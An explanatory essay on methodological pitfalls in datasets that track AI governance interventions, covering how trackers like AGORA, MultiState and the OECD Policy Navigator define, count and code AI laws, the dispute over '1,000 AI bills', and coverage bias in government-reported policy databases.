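# Methodological pitfalls in comparative datasets of AI governance interventions

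## What are AI policy datasets, and what are they used for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, regulations, standards and commitments that governments, companies and other bodies use to try to steer how people build and use AI. An *intervention* is a single measure of this kind, such as a statute on chatbots, an executive order on federal purchasing or a company's published safety commitment. Universities, think tanks, professional associations and international organisations collect interventions in *trackers*, which are regularly updated databases. Lawyers use them to find out what a client must do, officials use them to borrow wording for bills, and researchers use them to compare jurisdictions, find neglected subjects and argue about which policies work.

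People use AI policy datasets because there are too many bills for most people to read. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page from a US firm that tracks state bills for hundreds of clients, counts fewer than 200 AI bills in the state legislatures in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. People who rely on a dataset instead of the bills also rely on its makers' decisions about what to include, how to label it and when to review it again. A methodological pitfall in this field is a way in which one of those decisions leads a careful reader to a false conclusion.

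### One law as a row

A tracker is a table in which each row is one *case* and each column holds one kind of information. The makers decide what counts as a case, which may be a law, a section of a law, or a state in a given year. Some columns hold plain facts, such as a title or a date. Others hold *codes*, which are labels that a coder assigns to each case by following written instructions called the codebook.

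The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), usually cited as HB 452, is a good example because it is short. It covers mental health chatbots, which hold conversations like those a patient has with a therapist. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before a user first gets access, when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. Its supplier may not sell what users type, or use it to choose which products to advertise to them. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. A supplier that writes, files and follows a detailed safety policy gains a defence in certain cases under the state's professional licensing law.

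AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a tracker that Georgetown University runs with partners at Purdue University. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), the public page from the Georgetown unit behind AGORA, reduces the act to roughly this:

| Column | Entry for HB 452 |
|---|---|
| Issuing authority | State of Utah |
| Proposed | 10 February 2025 |
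| Status | Enacted, 25 March 2025 |
| Applies mainly to | Private sector |
| Governance strategies | 16 codes |
| Incentives for compliance | 2 codes |
| Summary | One sentence on data sharing, advertising, disclosure, the legal defence and enforcement |
| Full text | Unofficial copy |

AGORA's staff call their codes "tags"; the word makes no difference.

AGORA has no column for the date a law takes effect. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* lists one column for the proposal date and another for the date of the latest status, and "enacted" covers both laws in force and laws that will come into force later. *UT HB0452* (2025), from the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, shows that Utah's HB 452 was introduced on 10 February, passed on 12 March and signed on 25 March. The act took effect on 7 May, so suppliers had no duties under it until six weeks after enactment. AGORA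 users can learn this from the last line of the archived text, but not by sorting or filtering the date columns.

The dataset also has no column for an *outcome*, meaning what a policy is supposed to change. Here, that might be the share of chatbots that disclose what they are or the number of users who come to harm. The row describes the text of the act, so it would be the same if every supplier in Utah ignored the act.

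Other organizations classify the same law differently. Digital Policy Alert's *Disclosure requirements in Artificial Intelligence Amendments Act (HB 452)* (2025) has columns for policy area ("design and testing standards"), policy instrument ("design requirement") and regulated economic activity ("ML and AI development"), and lists the law's status as "in force". *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), a chart from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, groups the law's individual duties under headings such as advertising and cites the section of the act for each.

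### From document to data

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, was published in 2024, the year AGORA launched. It describes the steps for turning a document into a row in unusual detail, so AGORA's procedure can serve as a model.

Staff first search official sources such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register, partly with saved queries, and go through other people's trackers and researchers' informal lists. A screener then checks each candidate against the *scope rule*, the written test for whether a document enters the dataset. AGORA's rule admits a law, standard or other governance text only if it deals "directly and substantively" with how people build, deploy or use AI. The rule excludes a bill that mentions AI only in its preamble. It also excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even though the act bears on discriminatory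 software, but it would admit a later regulation applying the act to AI.

When a document passes screening, the screener finds the authoritative text and fills in the title, dates and issuing body. Staff divide long documents into segments. They also split up "packages" such as the annual US defence authorisation act, which has a few AI provisions among hundreds of pages on other matters, and make each AI-related part a separate AGORA document. A language model drafts summaries. A human annotator then reads the text, corrects the summary and decides which of 77 codes apply. A second annotator, the validator, reviews the result and resolves any disagreements with the first. The team then publishes the record on the website and in a bulk file. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) reached version 1.30.0 in June 2026. The team publishes some records before validation and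 flags them so that users can filter them.

Screening errors in this procedure are harder to detect than coding errors. Two people check the codes, but in the 2024 procedure one person makes the screening decision and is encouraged to ask colleagues about hard cases. A user can catch a wrong code by comparing the published table with the text, but a wrongly rejected document never appears in the table. Arnold and colleagues complain that earlier trackers tend not to publish their criteria for including documents. Without those criteria, users cannot even guess what kinds of documents are missing.

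Social scientists distinguish between the *reliability* of coding, which is how far independent coders give the same case the same code, and its *validity*, which is how far a code measures the thing it is named after. Coders can agree perfectly and still produce a misleading column, as HB 452 shows. AGORA's codebook has a code for "evaluation", which covers requiring or encouraging the systematic evaluation of AI systems. HB 452 mentions testing only in the list of things a supplier's policy must describe if the supplier wants the legal defence. A supplier that doesn't want the defence need not test anything. Two coders could both correctly apply "evaluation", since the act encourages tests. But an analyst who then counted HB 452 among the laws that force companies to test their chatbots would be wrong, and no measure of agreement between the coders would reveal the mistake.

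### The main trackers

The trackers differ most in what they include. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* puts the number of initiatives tracked by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, at over 1,300. "Initiatives" is a broader category than laws. One entry, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), is for the Navigator itself, with a start year of 2019, the status "active", the label "non-binding" and an overview still "to be determined".

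The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, is at the other extreme. Its chart of 3 March 2026 shows eight signed laws, with a column for each of twelve kinds of duty. Numbers in the cells show whether a duty falls on developers, deployers or distributors. Two of the eight laws are from Utah, but Utah's HB 452 is missing because the IAPP leaves out laws that apply to a single sector. That exclusion is defensible for a chart that has to fit on a page, but it matters more now, since the IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes state lawmakers in 2026 turning away from general AI statutes and towards separate bills on health care, employment and mental health.

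Two more sources on the states are the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, and the Future of Privacy Forum. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* cites NCSL's figures for 2025. Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly statistical report with a chapter that counts AI laws by country.

The MIT AI Governance Map takes all its documents from AGORA. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to code them again by risk, sector and other dimensions. If both datasets show that few documents address some risk, the MIT map's result is not independent confirmation of AGORA's, because anything AGORA's screeners missed is missing from both. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the collection consists mostly of US federal documents and does not represent the world.

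| Tracker | Maker | Scope | How entries get in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | Georgetown University, with Purdue University | Documents that directly and substantively address AI; mostly US | Staff search, screen and code | More than 1,000 documents (March 2026) |
| OECD.AI Policy Navigator | OECD | Public AI policies and initiatives, binding or not | OECD analysts and national contact points submit them | Over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations |
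| Digital Policy Alert | St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade | Digital policy of all kinds, AI included | Staff log events such as a bill's introduction | A timeline for each measure |
| AI Index | Stanford University | Laws that mention AI, in more than 100 countries | Keyword searches of legislative records | Yearly totals by country |
| NCSL | National Conference of State Legislatures | US state bills on AI | Staff follow the legislatures | Over 1,000 bills in 2025; about 100 measures adopted, in 38 states |
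| MultiState | MultiState, a government relations firm | Any state bill related to AI, including study committees, self-driving cars and facial recognition | The firm's general bill tracking | 1,208 bills in 2025; 145 enacted |
| IAPP tracker | IAPP | State laws and bills on private-sector AI that are not confined to one sector | Staff read bills and chart their duties | 8 signed laws and more than 50 active bills (March 2026) |
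| Future of Privacy Forum charts | Future of Privacy Forum | Enacted state laws and their duties | Policy staff chart each law | Utah's 2025 laws in one chart |
| MIT AI Governance Map | MIT AI Risk Initiative | AGORA's documents | A language model codes them | More than 1,000 documents (March 2026) |

The totals for state laws in 2025 disagree, mostly because the makers draw the line around "AI law" in different places.

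### Looking up, describing, explaining

People use trackers to look up laws, describe a field, and claim that a policy caused something. Each use requires more of the data than the one before it.

A user looking up a law needs only that law's row to be right, even if the table has gaps elsewhere. Software now does some of these lookups. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) reports on a question-answering system that searches 947 AGORA documents, split into 7,893 passages. Such a system depends on the stored text matching the law, but AGORA's copy of HB 452 matches the Utah Legislature's substitute bill of 20 February 2025, which lawmakers amended before passing. The draft let a supplier pass personal data to an associated third party "in the ordinary course of business", provided it followed federal health privacy rules. The stricter final act lets a supplier share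 health information only as far as the chatbot needs it to function, and only with a contractor engaged for that purpose. The definition of generative AI also changed. AGORA labels its copy unofficial and links to the official source, so a lawyer who heeds the label can check the final act, but a program that reads the bulk file may well give the draft's answer.

To describe a field, researchers count interventions by place and subject. A single correct row is not enough for this. The tracker must find every kind of document about equally well, and the coders must apply each code consistently. AGORA's own staff use it this way in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025), which examines 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them parts of the annual defence acts.

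Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give a more elaborate description in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. Using 684 federal documents from AGORA and the MIT project's codes for 14 sectors and 24 risks, they measured breadth (the share of documents that mention a sector or risk) and depth (the share of those that set out specific governance measures, typically in a paragraph or more). They then compared the results with 272 experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability. The documents give a great deal of attention to public administration and national security. They give less to finance and health care, though the experts rate both as highly vulnerable.

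Hung and colleagues rightly say that this does not show that Washington neglects AI in banks and hospitals. AGORA's scope rule excludes securities law and other general statutes, which contain much of the regulation of banks. Splitting defence acts into many documents probably also raises the count for national security. The 684 documents include bills that never passed, so the counts measure what officials write about rather than what is legally binding.

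Claiming that a policy caused a change also depends on the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complaints about therapy chatbots in Utah fell from 100 a year to 70 after HB 452. If complaints would have fallen to 75 anyway because companies were improving their chatbots everywhere, the act prevented 5 complaints a year, not 30. Researchers can't observe the 75, so they have to estimate it, usually from places without such a law. Trackers are poorly suited to this because each row is a document, so a state that passed nothing has no row. Researchers must also find the complaints data elsewhere, and must know to measure from 7 May, when the act took effect, and not from 25 March, when it was signed.

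Even then, Utah would be an awkward test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* traces HB 452 partly to earlier work by the state's AI office, which had consulted interested parties and made an agreement with the supplier of a mental health chatbot for students. Utah officials were already attending to these products before the law existed, so any improvement afterwards might be partly due to that attention.

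Makers of trackers still want them to help show which interventions work. Arnold and colleagues' questions for AGORA include whether instruments with enforcement provisions are "successfully implemented", and what accounts for success or failure. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 meeting of a forum on international AI cooperation, where participants wanted maps of AI governance to capture what is working to reduce risk as well as which instruments exist.

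A single article can use counts of AI laws both to describe legislation and to explain it. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and 29 states enacting them, down from 39. Brennen suggests that federal efforts to override state AI laws "may have limited" the number of states, but notes that the states without new laws show no clear pattern by party or by the federal broadband money they stand to lose. This caution is warranted because, according to MultiState, the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Up to four of the ten missing states may have passed no AI law in 2026 because their legislatures had no regular session that year.

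## What counts as one AI governance intervention?

Published counts of the AI laws that US states enacted in 2025 range from 6 to 219. Both figures appear in *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact check written for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. The 6 comes from the IAPP's tracker as it stood in July, and the 219 from a database that Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab compiles from legislative records.

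Other counts fall in between. *The State of State AI*, by Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists 20 laws. The Transparency Coalition, another advocacy group, found 73 in 27 states. An NCSL official told a conference that autumn that states had enacted about 100, according to the business news site PYMNTS (2025). MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 136, and its *2025 State of State AI Policy* has 144 at the end of the year. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, a New York University study by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), counts 159.

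| Who counted | Laws | As of | What the count takes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP | 6 | July 2025 | Laws on private organisations that apply across sectors |
| Gluck and colleagues | 20 | October 2025 | Bills with direct implications for industry, nine of them still unsigned |
| Transparency Coalition | 73 | Late October 2025 | Laws on deepfakes, chatbots, health care and other subjects |
| NCSL | About 100 | Autumn 2025 | State measures on AI, including its use in government, schools and crime |
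| MultiState | 136 | 21 November 2025 | Any law related to AI, including study committees and self-driving cars |
| MultiState | 144 | End of 2025 | The same |
| Brennen and colleagues | 159 | Late 2025 | AI laws, as one of eight kinds of technology law |
| Vanderbilt | 219 | 11 August 2025 | All AI legislation in state records |

The counts range from 6 to 219 mostly because the counters differ in what they count as an AI law. Dates explain little of the range, since the largest figure, Vanderbilt's, is also one of the oldest. The date does matter within a single tracker. A PolitiFact article that Poynter (2025) republished puts NCSL's count at 75 or more in June, compared with about 100 a few months later.

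### Inside MultiState's 136

MultiState defines "AI-related" as covering everything its clients care about, so its count includes even budget items and "right to compute" laws, which protect people's access to computing power.

Of the 136 laws, 65 restrict deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real recordings of a person. Another 19 bind only public bodies; one of these requires California police to disclose when AI wrote a report. Another 26 contain no mandate, such as a Mississippi law on an AI study task force. The remaining 26 put duties on private companies that build AI systems (developers) or use them in their business (deployers). By the end of the year, the four groups had grown to 67, 22, 27 and 28 laws, respectively.

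For measuring how much new law AI companies faced, 26 is therefore a better starting point than 136. Even the 26 depends on judgement, because MultiState puts each law in one group and some laws belong in two. Texas SB 441 requires AI apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request. That is a duty on companies, but MultiState groups the law with those on deepfakes. Utah's AI Policy Act also fits both groups. MultiState gives it as the simplest example of a law without private-sector mandates, since it confirms that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. But MultiState also counts SB 332, which extended the act, among the 26 laws with mandates, since the act requires therapists and some other professionals to disclose their use of AI.

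Gluck and colleagues set out to count nearly the same thing as MultiState's 26, namely measures that create compliance work for companies. Only 12 of their 20 laws are on MultiState's list. Four of the other eight were still awaiting a governor's decision when they published. The remaining four were signed laws:

- Arkansas HB 1876, on who owns AI-generated content
- Connecticut SB 1295, which makes companies assess the impact of automated decisions
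- Montana SB 212, which requires a risk policy for AI in critical infrastructure
- Utah SB 226, which narrowed an earlier disclosure duty

MultiState lists 14 laws that Gluck and colleagues leave out. Their exclusions explain a few of these omissions. They skip housing bills, which would remove New York's law on rent-setting software, and laws that only extend older ones, which would remove Utah's SB 332. But they include health care, so their scope rule does not obviously explain why three laws on AI in insurers' treatment reviews are missing. Together, the two lists contain 30 signed laws, 12 of which appear on both.

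Scope and date can also change which states seem to lead. Winters and Weiland report that 62% of the 219 laws in the Vanderbilt database came from states Donald Trump won in 2024, and that California ranked only twelfth. Among MultiState's 26 laws with private-sector duties, California has eight, twice as many as any other state. The rankings differ partly because the Vanderbilt database also includes laws that impose no duties on companies. They also differ partly because of timing. Winters and Weiland used data from August, and Gluck and colleagues note that Republicans had sponsored close to 75% of enacted measures before a large wave of Californian bills reduced their share to about 41%. The August count is therefore a poor guide to which states regulate AI companies.

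### The "1,000 bills" dispute

The most influential count in national politics was of bills introduced rather than laws passed. On 9 May 2025 Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, reported that American lawmakers had introduced a thousand AI bills in little more than four months. They concluded that Congress should override state AI rules or impose a "learning period moratorium" on new ones. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a moratorium, which according to Poynter would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of 50 sets of rules would make the United States lose its race with China. In opposition, 260 state lawmakers from both parties and all 50 states wrote a letter against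 the provision. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it.

When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), referred to "over 1,000 different AI bills, creating a patchwork of rules", although a bill that has not passed creates no rules. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the figure appeared in a draft of the order but not in the signed version. It also reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, repeated the figure at the ceremony and added that over 100 of the bills had already passed. By March 2026 Sacks was citing 1,200 bills for the new year, according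 to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies.

While the moratorium was before Congress, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the bills behind the slogan in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. Adler found that roughly 40% did not seem to be about AI at all. Of the rest, roughly 90% placed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some of them helped the industry. About 80% of state bills never become law. Applied to 1,000 bills, these rates leave 600 about AI, 60 that bind developers and about 12 that pass. The last step assumes that strict bills pass as often as mild ones, which overstates the strict bills' chances, but the result is close to the actual count. Ten of the laws on MultiState's November list put duties on developers. For frontier AI, meaning the most advanced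 models, Adler estimated that no more than 40 or so proposed bills matter in a given year.

Frazier and Thierer had written that most state AI bills try to regulate "in some fashion". But in a chart in the supplement to Gluck and colleagues, which sorts NCSL's 2025 bills, only about 30% would put obligations on industry (295 would and 685 would not). The chart's title gives a total of 1,033, so 53 bills are unaccounted for. The 30% is about five times Adler's figure of 6%, but the two are compatible. Adler asked about companies that develop AI, while "industry" includes the hospitals, insurers and employers that use it, so the measured burden depends on which companies are counted.

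The figure also included measures exempted by the policies it was meant to support. The House moratorium exempted state laws that make AI easier to buy, deploy and operate, which several kinds of bill in the 1,000 do. The December order directs officials to draft a federal law overriding state laws, except those on child safety and governments' own use of AI. Sacks's "over 100" included the 19 public-sector laws in MultiState's November count, which the second exemption would protect.

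The worry about a patchwork remains, because it never depended on the number of bills. Frazier and Thierer's better argument is that bills in different states use open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions", and define "developer" and "deployer" differently, so a company may need separate legal advice and audits in each state. They add that this burden falls hardest on small firms. Colorado's governor raised a similar concern when signing the state's 2024 AI act, warning of a complex compliance regime that would deter competition. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless, but that this had changed. In January 2026 there were already too many substantive bills for him to read them all closely, with several competing approaches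 to each subject. Ball notes that the strictest state framework on data privacy generally becomes the national standard. If AI goes the same way, a single demanding California law could cost companies more than a hundred other laws combined.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the laws conflict, and Adler asked critics to name the contradictions. Two laws conflict when one state requires something that another forbids or requires differently. A table with one row per bill has no place to record conflicts between pairs of laws. Two researchers could settle the matter in a few weeks by taking the 26 or 30 laws that bind companies, comparing the duties that fall on the same company, and counting the conflicts. The result would be far more informative than another total.

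In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Giovanni Sartori (1970) used the term conceptual stretching for applying a specific term to cases that lack the properties it requires. He distinguished a concept's intension, the properties a thing must have to fall under it, from its extension, the things that do fall under it. Requiring fewer properties lets in more cases. Scholars can legitimately widen a study this way if they also move to a more general term, which Sartori called climbing the ladder of abstraction. About 1,000 bills fit the general description "a bill that mentions AI", but fewer than 300 fit "a bill that regulates AI companies", even on the most generous of the tallies above. Sacks's phrase "over 1,000 bills going through state legislatures to regulate AI" stretched the concept of AI regulation by using the larger count with the narrower description.

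### One bill, one law or one section

People who agree on what an AI law is can still disagree about how many there are. In many states, supporters of a proposal file the same text in both chambers, so two companion bills can lead to a single law. MultiState discloses that it merges New York's companion bills in its list of enacted laws but counts them separately in its list of introduced bills. This understates how often proposals succeed. If a legislature receives 40 proposals, each filed in both chambers, and adopts four, the tracker would record 80 bills and four laws, a success rate of 5% instead of 10%. MultiState's national rate for 2025, 136 laws from 1,136 bills, is 12% (the page rounds it to 10%), and the true share of proposals that passed must be somewhat higher.

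It is harder to decide how to count bills that states copy from one another. In *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, a forum post from before the analysis, Adler asked how many of the bills were distinct and how many were much the same bill proposed in many states. If 20 legislatures adopt one model text on deepfakes, every tracker records 20 laws. That count is right for a citizen who wants to know how many states ban deepfakes, but a company worried about a patchwork faces something close to one rule, and each further copy raises the count while making the country more uniform. Frazier and Thierer, for example, point to dozens of states with bills on algorithmic discrimination, but also mention that lawmakers from more than 45 states had coordinated the leading ones to try to produce a uniform law.

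Omnibus laws, by contrast, can lead to undercounting. New York's budget act for 2026, S 3008, contains rules for AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It also requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions both provisions in its online summary, but its table of enacted laws has only one row for the act, labelled "AI Companions". An analyst who counts pricing laws from that table will miss New York's.

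AGORA records parts of some laws as separate "documents", which can be as small as Section 4 of the Countering Human Trafficking Act of 2021. Splitting laws this way keeps minor provisions visible but changes the percentages. Suppose Congress passes nine AI laws, two on national security and one on banking, and also a defence act with 30 sections on military AI. If each act counts once, three of ten (30%) concern national security and one of ten (10%) concerns banking. If each section of the defence act counts separately, 32 of 39 documents (82%) concern national security and one (under 3%) concerns banking, though the legislation is the same.

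Whether to count sections or whole acts depends on the question. A compliance officer needs sections, because companies comply with individual sections. A political scientist studying how often legislatures act on AI needs whole acts, because a defence act gets one final vote however many AI sections it has. It is a mistake to count one and draw conclusions about the other.

Cases can also be counted more than once when they have several labels. Gluck and colleagues put some laws in more than one category. Utah's HB 452, the law on mental health chatbots, is listed under health, chatbots and liability. By the Future of Privacy Forum's figures, nine of the 20 laws are about particular uses of AI, ten about particular technologies and eight about liability. These add up to 27, so a pie chart of them would overstate the number of laws by seven.

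### Laws that never mention AI

A bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan must obey lending discrimination laws that are decades older than the software. The Emerging Technology Observatory leaves such laws out of its AGORA dataset because it considers general law with some bearing on AI a "potentially unbounded set" whose contents people could debate forever. AGORA's documentation warns users that the dataset cannot replace an analysis of the rules for a particular sector.

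Counting only AI-specific laws is reasonable, but it can make states with similar protections look different. Fraud is illegal in every state, whether or not it involves AI. Utah wrote this into its AI Policy Act, so it has a row in the dataset. A state whose lawmakers thought the point too obvious to legislate has none, though using a chatbot to commit fraud is illegal there too. Hayden observes that many AI consumer protection laws similarly clarify that what was already illegal remains so when AI is involved. Differences between states in a dataset of AI laws therefore partly reflect how often legislatures restate existing law.

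Counting only AI-specific rules can also distort comparisons between sectors. Suppose ten general rules and two AI-specific ones govern a bank's lending software, while only six rules, all AI-specific, govern a maker of delivery drones. An AI-only dataset will show the drone maker with three times as many rules as the bank, though the bank actually has twice as many. This error is systematic because regulators that already have broad powers have less need to write a document about AI, so the most heavily regulated sectors are the most likely to look neglected.

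This matters when reading Hung and colleagues' comparison of 684 federal documents with experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability. The mismatch looks large for finance. Experts gave the sector a median rating of 5 out of 5 on 17 of 24 risks, yet 93 of the documents (14%) mention it, compared with 415 (61%) for national security. Only a fifth of the documents that deal with fraud and scams mention finance.

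To rank the sectors, Hung and colleagues computed a gap for each combination of sector and risk. They rescaled the expert rating to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so that a 5 becomes 1. They then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For finance and fraud, a rating of 5 would give a gap of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. To get one figure per sector, they squared its 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Finance had the widest gap of any sector. When the researchers also accounted for how much detail the documents contained, finance and health care had the two widest.

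The size of these gaps means little. A sector with a middling rating of 3 scores 0.5, so it has no gap only if half the documents on each risk mention it. If all 14 sectors had that rating, closing every gap would require the average document to discuss seven sectors, and few laws do. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that most gaps are positive by construction and that only the ranking is meaningful. But the missing general law and the splitting of the defence acts both distort that ranking.

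Hung and colleagues know about the missing regulations but still think the gap deserves attention, because AI could bring risks to banks and hospitals that general rules do not address, such as decisions nobody can explain. This is plausible, but their data provide no evidence for or against it. They also suggest that where federal coverage is limited, these industries may have to manage the risks themselves or leave them to the states. That would follow only if the general rules did not apply to AI.

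This can be checked one sector at a time. For fraud in banking, for example, a researcher could list the federal rules that already require banks to prevent it, identify those that apply whatever software a bank uses, and see how much of the gap remains. Only a limited number of laws govern one risk in one industry, though there may be no limit to the general laws that bear on AI.

### Deciding what the word means

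Researchers on democracy ran into the same problem earlier. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (Munck and Verkuilen 2002) reviewed nine well-known datasets that scored countries on how democratic they were. It separated three tasks that the datasets' makers had tended to blur, which were defining what democracy consists of, measuring each part, and combining the parts into a score. Many of the faults it found came from the definitions. Freedom House, which rates countries every year, used a definition that was too broad. It included matters such as property rights and freedom from war, so if a scholar used its scores to test whether democracies avoid war, the result would be partly true by definition. The Polity dataset, which reaches back to the early nineteenth century, used a definition that was too narrow. It had no measure of who was allowed to vote, so a country could score as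 fully democratic while barring women from the polls.

Counts of AI laws have similar faults. MultiState defines "AI-related" so broadly that its total can rise because a state spent money on AI courses. The IAPP's *US State AI Legislation* excludes deepfakes, the most popular subject of state AI laws in 2025. AGORA excludes general law, much as Polity omits the right to vote. Both choices save a great deal of labour but leave out something that many users will assume is included.

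A definition also has to be precise enough to sort real cases. Suppose a researcher defines an intervention as an act meant to change how people build or use AI, and wants to know how many of MultiState's 136 laws qualify. The bans on deepfakes do, and so do the duties on companies and public bodies. The researcher will have to read all 26 laws that MultiState classes as containing no mandate, because a law can change how people use AI without imposing a duty. Among those 26, the Mississippi task force probably doesn't qualify, since it only studies AI. But Connecticut's SB 1377 allows the testing of self-driving cars, which clearly changes where people may use AI.

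## Which policies do the datasets miss?

A scope rule applies only to the documents that a tracker's makers find. Suppose country X has 100 AI policies and country Y has 150, and a tracker finds 90% of X's policies but only 40% of Y's. The tracker will list 90 policies for X and 60 for Y, so X will seem to have 50% more policies than Y, when Y actually has 50% more than X. This error is called *coverage bias*, and it arises when a tracker's makers are more likely to find some policies than others.

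Suppose country X has 100 policies and country Y has 150, and a tracker finds 90% of X's but only 40% of Y's. It lists 90 policies for X and 60 for Y, which reverses their order. The listed ratio of X to Y is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the coverage rates, or 100/150 × 90/40 = 1.5. If the tracker found 40% of the policies in both countries, it would list 40 and 60, which is the right order despite the low coverage. With 90% coverage of X, the order is right only if the tracker finds more than 60% of Y's policies. For comparing countries, a small dataset that misses the same share of policies in each country is therefore better than a large one that misses different shares.

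Coverage can also differ between kinds of policy in the same country. Suppose a government has 20 binding laws and 80 guidance documents, and a tracker includes 18 of the laws and 24 of the guidance documents. Laws then make up 43% of the tracker's entries but only 20% of the policies, so the government looks stricter than it is.

### Policies that governments report

The OECD gets much of its data from governments. Each country can appoint officials, called national contact points, to enter its policies in an online survey that the OECD has run since 2019. In its *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, the OECD asks them to pick at least one of 25 policy instruments for each initiative and to answer further questions, including whether anyone has evaluated it. An initiative must mention AI or a related field such as automated decision-making.

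Susan Aaronson of George Washington University audited the database as it stood on 25 August 2022, when it had 814 entries from 61 countries and the European Union. She and a research assistant, Emily Tyler, compared the entries with the governments' own websites. Aaronson published the results in *Building Trust in AI* (2023).

Thirty entries were blank and four repeated others, which left 780. Australia, for example, listed one technology roadmap under two titles. Poland also entered a "Policy for AI Development in Poland" twice, with different dates, but Aaronson's list of the four duplicates does not include it, so the real number was probably higher. Other entries had little to do with AI policy. Italy listed its Cineca supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969. The research consortium behind it is that old, but Aaronson thinks the centre itself probably is not. Portugal listed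 Simplex, a programme to simplify administrative procedures, and Aaronson could find no mention of AI in it.

Omissions are harder to detect, but international agreements reveal some of them, because each agreement should be listed under every government that took part. Denmark listed a Nordic-Baltic declaration on AI and Germany listed GAIA-X, a European cloud platform, but many other governments took part in such projects without reporting them. Only Argentina and Egypt listed their part in UNESCO's work on an agreement about the ethics of AI. If eight countries sign a declaration and one reports it, the survey contains one of the eight entries it should have. Researchers can't calculate this share for purely domestic policies because they don't know how many exist.

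OECD staff who read a draft of the audit replied that contact points may lack complete or current information from all the agencies that work on AI, and that some countries report everything they do while others report less. This explains the gaps well, but it also means that the number of entries partly reflects reporting habits. Colombia and Turkey were among the governments with the most entries, although neither is a leading producer of AI research. Russia had endorsed the OECD's AI principles through the G20 but had no entries, which shows only that it had not reported any. An earlier draft, Aaronson's *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* (2022), treats the choices that national officials make as evidence of their priorities, which is a reasonable use of the data and safer than counting policies.

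The audit's best-known finding is about evaluations, which are studies of whether a programme met its objectives. Governments said that 48 of the 780 initiatives had been evaluated, but Aaronson found four evaluations.

| What Aaronson found behind the claim | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| An evaluation | 4 |
| An evaluation apparently in progress, with no methodology | 3 |
| No link | 27 |
| A report that did not evaluate the programme | 8 |
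| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government site without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document that Aaronson could not translate | 1 |

The OECD answered that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them, and that it encourages governments to do so. Aaronson countered that some programmes had begun decades earlier. The OECD's point is stronger for most entries, because only a handful of programmes were that old, such as a Belgian research scheme from 1986, and some of their dates were doubtful. The figure of four is also a minimum, because governments may have done evaluations that readers cannot reach through the database.

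In 2025 the OECD replaced the database with its Policy Navigator, which shows when each entry last changed (*Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*). Users can now exclude entries that have not been updated for years, which partly solves the problem of stale data. The OECD also plans a simpler form for contact points to submit initiatives directly. But national officials still choose much of what goes in, so the reasons for the omissions remain. The redesign also makes the totals hard to compare over time. The number of entries has grown by about 60% since the audit, from 814 to over 1,300, and an unknown part of that growth comes from more governments taking part and from easier reporting.

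### Policies that staff find by hand

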